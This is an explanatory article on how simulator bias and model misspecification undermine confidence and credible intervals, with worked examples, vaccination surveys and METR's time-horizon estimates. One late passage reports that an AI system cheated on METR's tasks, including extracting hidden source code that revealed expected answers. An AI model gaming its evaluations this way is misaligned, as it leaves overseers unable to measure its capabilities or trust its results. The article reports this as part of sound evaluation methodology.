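# Confidence intervals from misspecified models and learned simulators

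## What a confidence interval from a simulation covers

A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample to show how precisely the sample estimates an unknown number. If many people drew fresh samples and calculated 95% intervals in the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the number. Engineers and scientists also calculate these intervals for simulations, where the sample consists of artificial outcomes from a computer model. Developers of AI systems do the same when they test a system on simulated people or in a simulated environment, which costs far less than testing it in the world. They often use a *learned simulator*, a model that is fitted to data and generates artificial outcomes, such as an environment's next state or a user's next message. The resulting interval usually measures how much the answer would change if the simulation ran again. It does not account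 for differences between the simulator and the world.

Suppose a developer has built a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds, and wants to know before release what share of its conversations will include a refund that company policy forbids. That share is the *target quantity*, the real-world number the interval is meant to contain. The developer fits a language model to the customers' side of conversation logs from an earlier assistant, then has the new assistant talk to the simulated customers. In 400 simulated conversations, the assistant grants 16 forbidden refunds, a failure rate of 4%. The textbook formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the estimate) of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400), or 0.98 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives an interval from 2.1% to 5.9%.

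### Three sources of error

*Sampling error* is the part of an estimate's error that comes from having a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Here it has two sources. The developer ran the simulator only 400 times, and the sampling error from this is called *Monte Carlo error*. The developer also fitted the simulator to a finite set of logs, and another set of the same size would have produced slightly different simulated customers.

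Another error comes from neither sample. Suppose the simulator is designed so that every customer states the whole request in the opening message. Real customers sometimes change their request halfway through, and the assistant tends to make mistakes when they do. No setting of the simulator's parameters produces such a customer, so the model is *misspecified*, meaning it cannot reproduce the process that generated the real data, however many logs the developer gives it. The resulting gap between the simulator's long-run answer and the target quantity is *simulator bias*. Misspecification is only one cause of this bias, since a simulator that reproduced the old logs perfectly would still be biased if the new assistant's customers differed from the old ones.

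Some notation separates the three. Let θ be the target quantity and r̂ the failure rate observed in the runs. Let r be the rate this particular simulator would show after unlimited runs, and r* the rate the same kind of simulator would show after unlimited runs if the developer had also fitted it to unlimited logs. Then

r̂ − θ = (r* − θ) + (r − r*) + (r̂ − r)

total error = simulator bias + fitting error + Monte Carlo error

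The identity holds for any simulator because the intermediate terms cancel. More runs shrink only the Monte Carlo error, which halves when the number of runs quadruples. More logs shrink the fitting error. Neither reduces the simulator bias, because with more data a misspecified model converges to its own best approximation, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value.

Simulation specialists have long worked with parts of this sum. Barton and Rhodes-Leader (2023), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Simulation Output Parameters*, split the error of a simulated result into an "extrinsic" part, from estimating the simulator's inputs with finite data, and an "intrinsic" part, from finite runs. They mention that inputs can also be wrong because of unrepresentative sampling or processes that change over time, but they assume both away to focus on finite data. Their equation is therefore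 the identity above without its bias term. Carnegie Mellon's *Simulation for Inference I* (2020), a lecture on the bootstrap, also separates estimation from modelling. Bootstrap methods gauge an estimate's variability by recomputing it on resampled or model-generated data. The lecture recommends more replications to reduce simulation error, and careful statistical modelling to reduce the error from using an estimated distribution in place of the true one.

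How much of the total error an interval covers depends on what varied in its calculation. The developer's interval of 2.1% to 5.9% holds the fitted simulator fixed, so it covers only Monte Carlo error. This is often as far as simulation practice goes. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014), in *Advanced Tutorial*, describe the effect of not knowing the true input distributions as "often unmeasured". A more careful developer would refit the simulator on resampled logs and include the spread of the resulting answers in the interval. If that spread had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the interval would extend at least about one point to either side, however many runs the developer made. This wider interval would reflect the uncertainty better, but it still wouldn't account for customers who change their minds.

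### Coverage when the centre is wrong

*Coverage* is how often, over repeated samples, an interval contains the target quantity. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, stressed that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes a long sequence of intervals computed from valid models, not any single interval. Greenland and colleagues add that methods that assume no particular distribution are also subject to this condition, because they still depend on random sampling or randomisation.

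It is easy to calculate what happens when the condition fails through bias alone. Suppose the estimate varies from one batch of runs to the next along a bell curve with standard error SE, and that the curve centres on θ + b instead of θ. The interval runs from 1.96 SE below the estimate to 1.96 SE above it, so it contains θ exactly when the estimate lies within 1.96 SE of θ. The estimate's distance from θ, in units of SE, equals b/SE plus a standard normal variable Z. The interval therefore succeeds when Z falls between −1.96 − b/SE and 1.96 − b/SE. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that Z is below x,

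coverage = Φ(1.96 − b/SE) − Φ(−1.96 − b/SE).

Coverage is 95% when the bias b is zero, and otherwise depends only on |b|/SE. A bias of a quarter of a standard error lowers coverage only slightly, to 94%. A bias of one standard error lowers it to 83%, and a bias of two standard errors lowers it to below 50%.

Now suppose the simulator's long-run failure rate is 4%, the true rate is 5%, and the logs are so plentiful that fitting error is negligible. The one-percentage-point gap is then entirely simulator bias, and the developer chooses only the number of runs.

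| Simulated conversations | Standard error (points) | Interval when the estimate is 4% | Coverage of the true 5% | Coverage of the simulator's own 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.98 | 2.08% to 5.92% | 82% | 95% |
| 1,600 | 0.49 | 3.04% to 4.96% | 47% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 3.62% to 4.38% | 0.08% | 95% |

These figures are based on a known standard error and an exact bell curve, but both are only approximations when just 16 failures are expected in 400 runs. An exact count of the possible outcomes, with the standard error recalculated from each batch, shows the same decline. The intervals cover the true rate about 73% of the time with 400 runs, 47% with 1,600 and 0.2% with 10,000.

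More runs measure the simulator's failure rate more precisely, so the interval correctly narrows around that rate. But the true rate lies a fixed distance away. The interval at 400 runs was wide enough to include it only because Monte Carlo error was large, not because the interval accounted for the simulator's bias. Increasing the number of runs to 10,000 reduces the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the estimate and the truth from 1.4 points to 1.02. A developer who reports 4% from 10,000 runs is therefore usually a little closer to the truth than one who reports 4% from 400, but the narrower interval understates the remaining error much more.

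A larger bias makes the interval fail with fewer simulated answers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no survey question that a language model answers in place of people. The true share of "yes" is 40%, while the model's long-run share is 60%. The interval misses the true share from about 18 simulated answers onward, even though it is wider than the textbook formula gives.

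### Wrong width and wrong centre

An interval can also be too narrow even when its centre is right. Suppose the developer generates the 1,600 conversations from 160 simulated customer profiles, ten per profile, and conversations that share a profile tend to fail together. The runs then carry less information than 1,600 independent ones, so the textbook standard error is too small. If the correlation between failures in the same profile is 0.2, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the textbook one, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the simulator's own failure rate only about 76% of the time.

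This interval has the wrong width, but the developer can see from the runs that failures cluster by profile and can recalculate the standard error with profiles as the unit. The problem is also easier to handle because it doesn't get worse as the test grows. With ten conversations per profile, the interval covers the simulator's rate about 76% of the time at both 160 and 16,000 profiles.

When the centre is wrong, by contrast, coverage falls towards zero as runs accumulate, and the problem can't be detected from the runs because they all come from the same biased source. Widening the interval could still restore coverage. At 10,000 runs, the developer in the example would need to extend it about 1.3 points to either side instead of 0.4. But nearly all of that margin is bias, and the developer could learn its size only from outside the simulator, for instance by comparing simulated with real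 conversations.

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, proposes "bias-eliminated coverage" to distinguish bias from incorrect interval width. It measures how often the intervals contain the average of the estimates, whether or not that average equals the true value. If this figure is 95% while ordinary coverage is poor, the intervals have the right width but the wrong centre, as in the last two columns of the table above. The tutorial also notes that coverage doesn't always keep falling as the sample grows. If the bias shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, coverage stays below 95% but falls no further. This exception doesn't apply to a fixed simulator, because running it again doesn't change how it works and so doesn't reduce its bias.

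### The 2021 vaccination surveys

Surveys, like simulators, can produce large samples that are easy to obtain but biased. In early 2021, several organisations surveyed American adults online about whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was also compiling counts of doses given, which provided an independent benchmark. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three of the surveys with this benchmark.

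The largest of the early vaccination surveys, by the Delphi research group and Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. At the end of May it estimated vaccine uptake at 70%, against 53% in the CDC's figures, according to the Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* (2021). The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, overestimated uptake by 14 points. An Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people a wave was much closer to the CDC's figures, and its 95% intervals contained them in 10 of 11 waves.

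A sample of 250,000 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 points to either side, even after allowing for the survey's weighting. An error of 17 points is then about 150 standard errors, so the coverage formula gives practically zero. The Delphi–Facebook overestimate was still between 14 and 20 points when Bradley and colleagues allowed for a 5% error in the CDC's counts, which had faults such as late reports from the states.

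Some of the causes were visible in the survey's design. Delphi–Facebook did not weight its answers by education. People without a college degree were less likely to report a vaccination, and their share of the weighted sample was nearly 20 percentage points below their share of the population. Weighting for known differences was not enough to remove the error, since Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May.

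A small sample can also produce an interval centred on the wrong value. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 percentage points, and a designed survey of about 2,700 overestimated it by 14. The Axios–Ipsos poll did well because it drew its panel from postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home.

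Bradley and colleagues also calculated how large a simple random sample would need to be to have the same mean squared error (the squared bias plus the variance) as a given survey. For Delphi–Facebook in April 2021, it was fewer than 10 people. For comparison, a random sample of nine people has a typical error of about 17 percentage points on a question that splits the country evenly.

The same calculation works for the refund assistant. If the true failure rate is 5% and the simulator's bias is one percentage point, 400 simulated conversations estimate the rate about as accurately as 242 randomly chosen real ones. Ten thousand simulated conversations are about as accurate as 457 real ones, and no number of them is more accurate than 475. Bradley and colleagues could work out their figure because the CDC had counted the doses, but a developer who has not yet released the assistant has no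 comparable count of real failures.

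## What the bootstrap estimates when the model is wrong

The developer of the refund assistant has logs from the earlier assistant, a simulator fitted to those logs, and the results of running that simulator. A bootstrap can start from any of these, and the choice determines which errors the interval accounts for.

### Three ways to bootstrap a simulator

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, recalculates an estimate on many substitute data sets because the analyst usually has only one real data set. Its versions differ in where the substitutes come from.

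In the *resampling bootstrap*, also called non-parametric, the substitutes come from the real data. For the refund assistant it has four steps:

1. Draw as many conversations from the logs as the logs contain, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the simulator to this new set.
3. Run the new assistant against the refitted simulator 400 times and record the failure rate.
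4. Repeat the first three steps several hundred times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded rates.

The *parametric bootstrap* differs only in where the conversations come from. The developer runs the fitted simulated customers against the earlier assistant until there are as many artificial conversations as real ones, refits the simulator to the artificial ones, and continues as before. If the simulator copies the customers well, the artificial logs vary as real logs would. But if it has no customers who change their request halfway through, the artificial logs won't either, and the spread of the answers will leave out whatever variation those customers cause.

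The procedure that takes the least computation is to resample the outputs of one fixed simulator. The developer draws 400 results with replacement from the original 400, recalculates the failure rate and repeats. For a simple rate, the developer can work out the spread of the recalculated rates by hand, because it equals the textbook standard error.

| Source of the substitute data | Monte Carlo error | Fitting error | Simulator bias |
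|---|---|---|---|
| Real logs, with the simulator refitted each time | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Artificial logs from the fitted simulator, with refitting | Covered | Covered if the simulator reproduces how real logs vary | Not covered |
| Outputs of one fixed simulator | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

With a fitting error of half a percentage point, as before, resampling the logs and refitting the simulator widens the developer's original interval to about 1.8% to 6.2%. The wider interval still doesn't account for simulator bias, because every refitted simulator has the same limitations as the original. The ensembles of environment models that some reinforcement-learning researchers fit to resampled logs miss this bias for the same reason.

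Resampling real data avoids using the simulator's assumptions to create new data sets, but the resampled units must be roughly independent. Carnegie Mellon's bootstrap lecture shows why this matters with the number of lynx trapped each year in the Mackenzie River area of Canada from 1821 to 1934. A model predicts each year's catch from the previous two years, and its estimated coefficient on the previous year is 1.15. The parametric bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.28 for this coefficient. Because neighbouring years are related, the lecture resamples blocks of three consecutive years instead of single years, and the interval becomes 0.38 to 0.76, which is entirely below the original estimate. Reflecting the interval around that estimate, a common refinement, gives 1.54 to 1.93, which is entirely above it.

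The short blocks are the likely cause. The refitted model learns from runs of three consecutive years, but only a third of these runs fall within a single block. The rest cross between blocks from different decades, whose catches are unrelated. The developer would face a similar problem if the same customers appeared many times in the logs. It would then be better to resample customers than conversations.

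### The value a wrong model converges to

To say what any of these intervals is centred on, it helps to follow a misspecified model as the data grow. Let g be the true distribution of an observation X, and let f(x; λ) be the probability that the model gives to outcome x when its parameter is λ. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model is from the truth:

KL(g, f) = E[log g(X)] − E[log f(X; λ)],

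where E is the average over the true distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The *pseudo-true value* λ* is the parameter value that makes it smallest.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, estimates λ* even if the analyst doesn't intend it to. It picks the λ̂ that maximises the average of log f(Xᵢ; λ) over the sample. As the sample grows, that average approaches E[log f(X; λ)]. The divergence depends on λ only through this expectation, which enters with a minus sign, so maximising the expectation minimises the divergence, and λ̂ converges to λ*. A Bayesian posterior concentrates around the same value under similar conditions.

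The distance from a model to the truth is hard to estimate because it includes the term E[log g(X)], which is usually unknown. This term cancels when an analyst compares two models. *Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence* (2021), a paper on model choice in ecology, uses this cancellation. It resamples real data to put an interval on the difference between two models' divergences from the truth, after a penalty for the number of parameters. With enough data, the comparison picks the closer of two wrong models with near certainty, though that model may still be far from the truth.

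An estimate that settles on λ* also varies around it, and the model's own formula for that variation can be wrong. Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982 gave a version that doesn't require the model to be correct:

Var(λ̂) ≈ A⁻¹ B A⁻¹ / n,

A = −E[∂² log f(X; λ*) / ∂λ²] and B = Var[∂ log f(X; λ*) / ∂λ].

Statisticians call this the *sandwich variance*, because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. A measures how sharply the fit worsens as λ moves away from λ*, and B measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between observations. (With several parameters, both are matrices.) The formula comes from approximating the average slope near λ* by a straight line that falls at rate A. The slopes sum to zero at λ̂, so λ̂ − λ* is approximately A⁻¹ times the average slope at λ*, and that average has variance B/n.

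When the model is correct, A equals B and the formula reduces to A⁻¹/n, the variance that statistical software usually reports by default. White also used the difference between A and B to test for misspecification. In large samples, resampling the real data and refitting the model gives about the same variance as the sandwich formula. In smaller samples, the bootstrap has an advantage because the formula relies on a large-sample approximation. The ecology paper reports that its measure of evidence reached its large-sample form only when samples were quite large.

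### An example with daily incident counts

Suppose a company records how many incidents its assistant causes each day for 100 days. The true mean is 4 and the true variance is 16. An analyst models the counts as Poisson, the standard distribution for independent events that occur at a constant rate. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the model cannot fit these counts. The counts vary more than the model allows because incidents bunch on bad days, for instance after a faulty update.

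For the Poisson model, log f(x; λ) = x log λ − λ − log x!. Its slope in λ, x/λ − 1, averages zero when λ equals the true mean of 4, so the pseudo-true value is 4. Then A = 4/4² = 1/4 and B = 16/4² = 1. The sandwich variance is 4 × 1 × 4 / n, or 16/n, while the Poisson model's formula gives 4/n. With 100 days, the correct standard error of the mean is 0.4 and the Poisson one is 0.2.

The parametric bootstrap reproduces the Poisson standard error of 0.2 because it generates every artificial data set with a variance of about 4. A nominal 95% interval then extends 1.96 × 0.2 to either side of the estimate. This is only 0.98 correct standard errors, so the interval covers the true mean about 67% of the time. Resampling the real days fixes this if the days are independent, because the resampled counts vary as much as the originals.

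| | Parametric bootstrap | Resampling real days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Interval for the mean when the estimate is 4 | 3.61 to 4.39 | 3.22 to 4.78 |
| Large-sample coverage of the true mean | 67% | 95% |
| Interval for the chance of an incident-free day | 1.2% to 2.7% | 0.8% to 4.0% |

The last row is about the chance of a day without incidents. An analyst using the model would estimate this as e^(−λ̂), which converges to e^(−4), or 1.8%. The true chance depends on the shape of the real distribution. If that distribution is negative binomial, which results when the daily incident rate itself follows a gamma distribution, a mean of 4 and a variance of 16 give a shape parameter of 4²/(16 − 4) = 4/3. The chance of an incident-free day is then (1/4)^(4/3), or 15.7%. The interval from the resampled days is wider than the parametric one but still far too low.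 With more data, both intervals shrink towards 1.8%.

Bootstrap software often reports an estimate of "bias" that can mislead here. It is the average of the bootstrap estimates minus the original estimate, so it measures how far a finite sample pulls the estimate from the model's own long-run answer. In this example, it would be about 0.15 percentage points. The error from using the wrong distribution is 13.9 points, and bootstrapping e^(−λ̂) gives no information about it.

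The data do show that the Poisson model is wrong. About 16 of the 100 days had no incidents, but the model predicts about two. An analyst could generate many Poisson data sets, count the incident-free days in each, and find that practically none has 16. The Carnegie Mellon lecture calls this kind of check "surrogate data". The analyst could also drop the model and report the observed share of incident-free days. From the seventh day of recording, the standard error of that share is smaller than the model's long-run error. The developer of the refund assistant can't use either remedy in the same way. The developer can use the logs to detect an unrealistic simulated customer, but the logs contain no failures by the new assistant because no customer has used it.

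### Whether the pseudo-true value is worth estimating

The statistician David Freedman objected to the sandwich estimator in a 2006 article, *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*. He argued that the sandwich adds little when the model is nearly right, because the usual standard errors are then nearly right too. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance, but the parameter probably has no useful meaning, so even an accurate standard error only measures how precisely the analyst has estimated the wrong quantity.

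Andreas Buja, Lawrence Brown, Richard Berk and colleagues replied to this criticism in *Models as Approximations* (2019). They treat a regression coefficient as a summary of whatever distribution produced the data, defined whether or not the regression model is true. The slope of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship still describes an average trend, and a reader may want to know that trend and its uncertainty. On this view, the sandwich estimator and the resampling bootstrap give valid intervals for a modest target, which the analyst has a duty to state.

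The incident counts support each side on a different question. The pseudo-true Poisson parameter equals the true mean, so correcting coverage from 67% to 95% is valuable to someone who wants the mean. But someone who uses the same parameter to plan staff cover for quiet days gets an answer about nine times too small. Freedman's choice between nearly correct and seriously wrong models omits those that are right about one feature and wrong about another. His warning still applies to a learned simulator, because its developer rarely has a theorem showing that it gets the failure rate right.

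Buja and colleagues also point out a drawback of their approach. When the relationship is curved, the best straight line depends on where the observations lie. A line fitted to y = x² has a slope of 1 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if x is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Two teams studying the same curve can therefore calculate valid intervals that disagree, because they are estimating different slopes. The same can happen when developers fit or test models on different mixtures of cases.

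### When the model's equations contradict each other

Economists often fit models through *moment conditions*, equations that certain averages must satisfy. Under a Poisson model, for example, the average count should equal λ and the average squared count should equal λ + λ². In the incident data, the average squared count is the variance plus the squared mean, 16 + 4² = 32. Matching the mean requires λ = 4 and matching the squared counts requires λ ≈ 5.18, so no value satisfies both equations. The *generalised method of moments* (GMM) chooses the parameter that minimises a weighted sum of squared mismatches. The pseudo-true value is about 5.17 if the two equations have equal weight, and 4 if the mean has all the weight. The target therefore depends on the weights, a technical choice unrelated to the incidents.

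Giurcanu and Presnell (2017), in *Bootstrap inference for misspecified moment condition models*, describe two earlier results for such models. Hall and Inoue showed in 2003 that the estimate is still approximately normally distributed around its pseudo-true value, with a spread that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The standard formula gives the wrong spread, so they derived a variance estimate that remains valid under misspecification. Lee used this estimate in 2014 to build bootstrap intervals and showed that they improve on the large-sample approximation even when the moment conditions are false.

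Another popular method, the *centred bootstrap*, fails in this setting. The moment conditions don't hold exactly in resampled data, even at the original estimate, so in 1996 Hall and Horowitz proposed subtracting the remaining mismatch to make them hold. This works well when the model is correct. When the model is misspecified, centring makes the resampled data satisfy conditions that the real data violate. Giurcanu and Presnell prove that it then gives the wrong distribution for tests about the parameters, while plain resampling gives the right one.

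The advantage is reversed for tests of the model itself. The *J-test* checks whether the mismatch is too large to be due to chance. With plain resampling, the artificial data contain the same mismatch as the real data, so a large test statistic looks ordinary. Giurcanu and Presnell prove that the probability that this test detects a wrong model falls to zero as the sample grows. Centred resampling does detect a wrong model. Using one method throughout therefore gives either unreliable parameter tests or a model check that is unlikely to detect a wrong model in a large sample. Giurcanu and Presnell propose a combined procedure that remains valid in both cases.

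These guarantees hold only if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the criterion is smooth with a single minimum, and the weights converge as the sample grows. Most importantly, they apply only to the pseudo-true value for the chosen weights. Giurcanu and Presnell note that even a confidence region for the mismatches may not identify which equation is wrong, because the mismatches are calculated from a parameter estimate that is itself inaccurate.

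### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes some of the most widely cited bootstrap intervals in AI. It measures an AI system's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the system completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR (2026) explains the calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, an analysis from March by Alexander Barry. About 230 tasks in about 80 families, most of them in software, range from one second to more than 20 hours. Each system typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

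chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the interval, METR draws families with replacement, then tasks within the chosen families, then attempts within the chosen tasks, and refits the curve each time.

METR's bootstrap resamples the data in layers and keeps the attempts at a task together. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in 83% of cases a system either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent given the fitted curve, so a parametric bootstrap that generated independent attempts would overstate how much information the data hold. METR's intervals instead reflect the small number of tasks, and they often span a factor of two in each direction. When METR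 enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks with version 1.1 in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026).

Some assumptions stay fixed in every round of the bootstrap. Until 3 March, METR's code mistakenly penalized steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Resampling could not have exposed the mistake, because the same penalty applied to every refitted curve.

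The shape of the curve is another fixed assumption. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of the curve, and a shallower curve can cross 50% later. Barry tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the system with the longest horizon at the time. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved its record. Other reasonable curves lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. These alternative estimates generally stayed inside METR's intervals, but the intervals are wide because the task suite is small. A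 larger suite would narrow them without making the curve any more accurate.

The task lengths are uncertain too, but METR's intervals treat them as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Guesses matter most for the longest tasks, and METR had to use them for most of these because it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data often are, and this would inflate the longest horizons. Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but he could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

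The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) has since split this uncertainty into random and systematic parts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The analysis reports that allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by 14%, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, whereas Barry's correction lowers them. The time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor cancels out of a growth rate. METR's data therefore support statements about the trend better than statements about any one system's horizon, unless the error grows with task length. That might happen if METR gave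 harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. The estimates for systems with horizons of 2–15 minutes changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the fitted curves from the two models were nearly the same. The flexible model predicted held-out tasks better on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

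Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability on the task suite, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's method may measure something useful that isn't quite a time horizon. This fits Buja and colleagues' view that a wrong model's parameter can still be a meaningful summary, provided that readers know what it summarises. In January, METR (2026) published a clarification in which one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

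The pseudo-true value also depends on the tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that systems are still weaker on tasks that require judgement. If success falls off differently on the added tasks, a horizon from the new suite has a different pseudo-true value, and an interval from the old suite does not indicate where that value lies.

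Scoring can matter more than any of these choices. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, over six times the upper limit of that interval.

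The resampling could not have revealed this gap, because METR scores the attempts before the bootstrap begins. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The width of that interval did indicate a problem, since discarding those attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The scoring rules also correspond to different target quantities, such as the length of task the system can complete within the rules and the length of task it can get the scoring program to accept. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing systems.

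## Credible intervals for parameters inferred through a simulator

A Bayesian analyst describes an unknown parameter with a probability distribution, called the *prior* before it is updated on the data and the *posterior* afterward. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

If the model is correct and the data are plentiful, a 95% credible interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. This result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, is the usual justification for treating a credible interval as a confidence interval. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the justification generally fails when the model is misspecified.

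### The width of a misspecified posterior

As the data grow, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, so both settle on the pseudo-true value. With A and B defined as in the sandwich variance, and n independent observations, the two spreads are:

| Spread of the posterior | Spread of the estimate over repeated samples |
|---|---|
| A⁻¹ / n | A⁻¹ B A⁻¹ / n |

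The posterior's spread matches the model's default variance formula, so it is right when the model is correct but otherwise does not reflect how much the data actually vary. More data can't fix this, because the posterior variance and the estimate's actual sampling variance shrink at the same rate.

In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, an analyst estimates a mean and assumes that the observations have a standard deviation of 1. Then A is 1 and B is the true variance. If the true standard deviation is 2, the credible interval is half as wide as it should be and covers the mean about 67% of the time, the same coverage as the Poisson interval for the incident counts. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be and covers the mean more than 99.9% of the time. Other true standard deviations can bring coverage arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%.

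One remedy for the width is the *bagged posterior*, which Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, call BayesBag. The analyst resamples the real data many times, calculates a posterior from each resampled set, and averages the posteriors. In large samples, each of these posteriors has variance A⁻¹/n, and their centres vary with the sandwich variance. The average therefore has variance

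A⁻¹ / n + A⁻¹ B A⁻¹ / n,

which is always larger than the sandwich variance alone. For the incident counts, this raises coverage of the true mean from 67% to about 97%. The price is an interval about 41% too wide when the model is correct. Huggins and Miller also derive an index of mismatch between model and data, and they tested the approach on linear, logistic and hierarchical regression models. Like other resampling methods, it needs roughly independent observations and leaves the interval centred on the pseudo-true value.

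### How simulation-based inference works

To calculate a posterior, an analyst needs the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each parameter value. For many simulators, nobody can calculate it. An epidemic simulator can generate case counts for a given infection rate, but the probability of a particular series of counts is a sum over every chain of infections that could have produced it.

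*Simulation-based inference* estimates the posterior from simulator runs alone. A popular version, *neural posterior estimation*, has four steps:

1. Draw many parameter values from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at each value. Analysts often reduce the output to a few summary statistics, such as the average number of infections and the day of the peak.
3. Train a neural network to take simulated data and return a probability distribution for the parameters that produced them.
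4. Give the network the real observation and read the credible interval from its output.

Other versions train the network to estimate the likelihood, or the ratio of the likelihood to the overall probability of the data. An older method, *approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC), uses no neural networks and keeps the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the real data.

*Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) explains that a misspecified simulator can cause two separate failures at the fourth step. The simulator's exact posterior may have the wrong centre or width, and a perfect network would reproduce that error. The network's output may also be far from the exact posterior, because the real observation is unlike any of the simulated data the network was trained on.

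### Overconfidence with a correct simulator

Networks can be inaccurate even without either of these failures. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) assumed a correct simulator and tested neural and ABC methods on seven problems, including a queue, a predator–prey model and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. They used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. To measure coverage, they simulated data from known parameters and counted how often the methods' credible regions contained those parameters.

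Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning that its regions contained the true parameters less often than they should. The problem was worse with few simulations, but a large number did not guarantee adequate coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of a typical single network, though sometimes not by enough. Training the five networks on resampled simulations was less reliable, perhaps because each then had fewer distinct examples. (This kind of bagging resamples the training simulations, whereas BayesBag resamples the real observations.)

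*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two later improvements. Balancing adds a training penalty that favours cautious posteriors, and in the experiments the resulting posteriors were often close to calibrated or underconfident. Bayesian neural networks, which account for uncertainty in the network's weights, also reduced overconfidence and can work with few simulations. Both methods aim to approximate the simulator's posterior more accurately or more cautiously, so neither corrects a simulator that is wrong.

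### Real data unlike the training data

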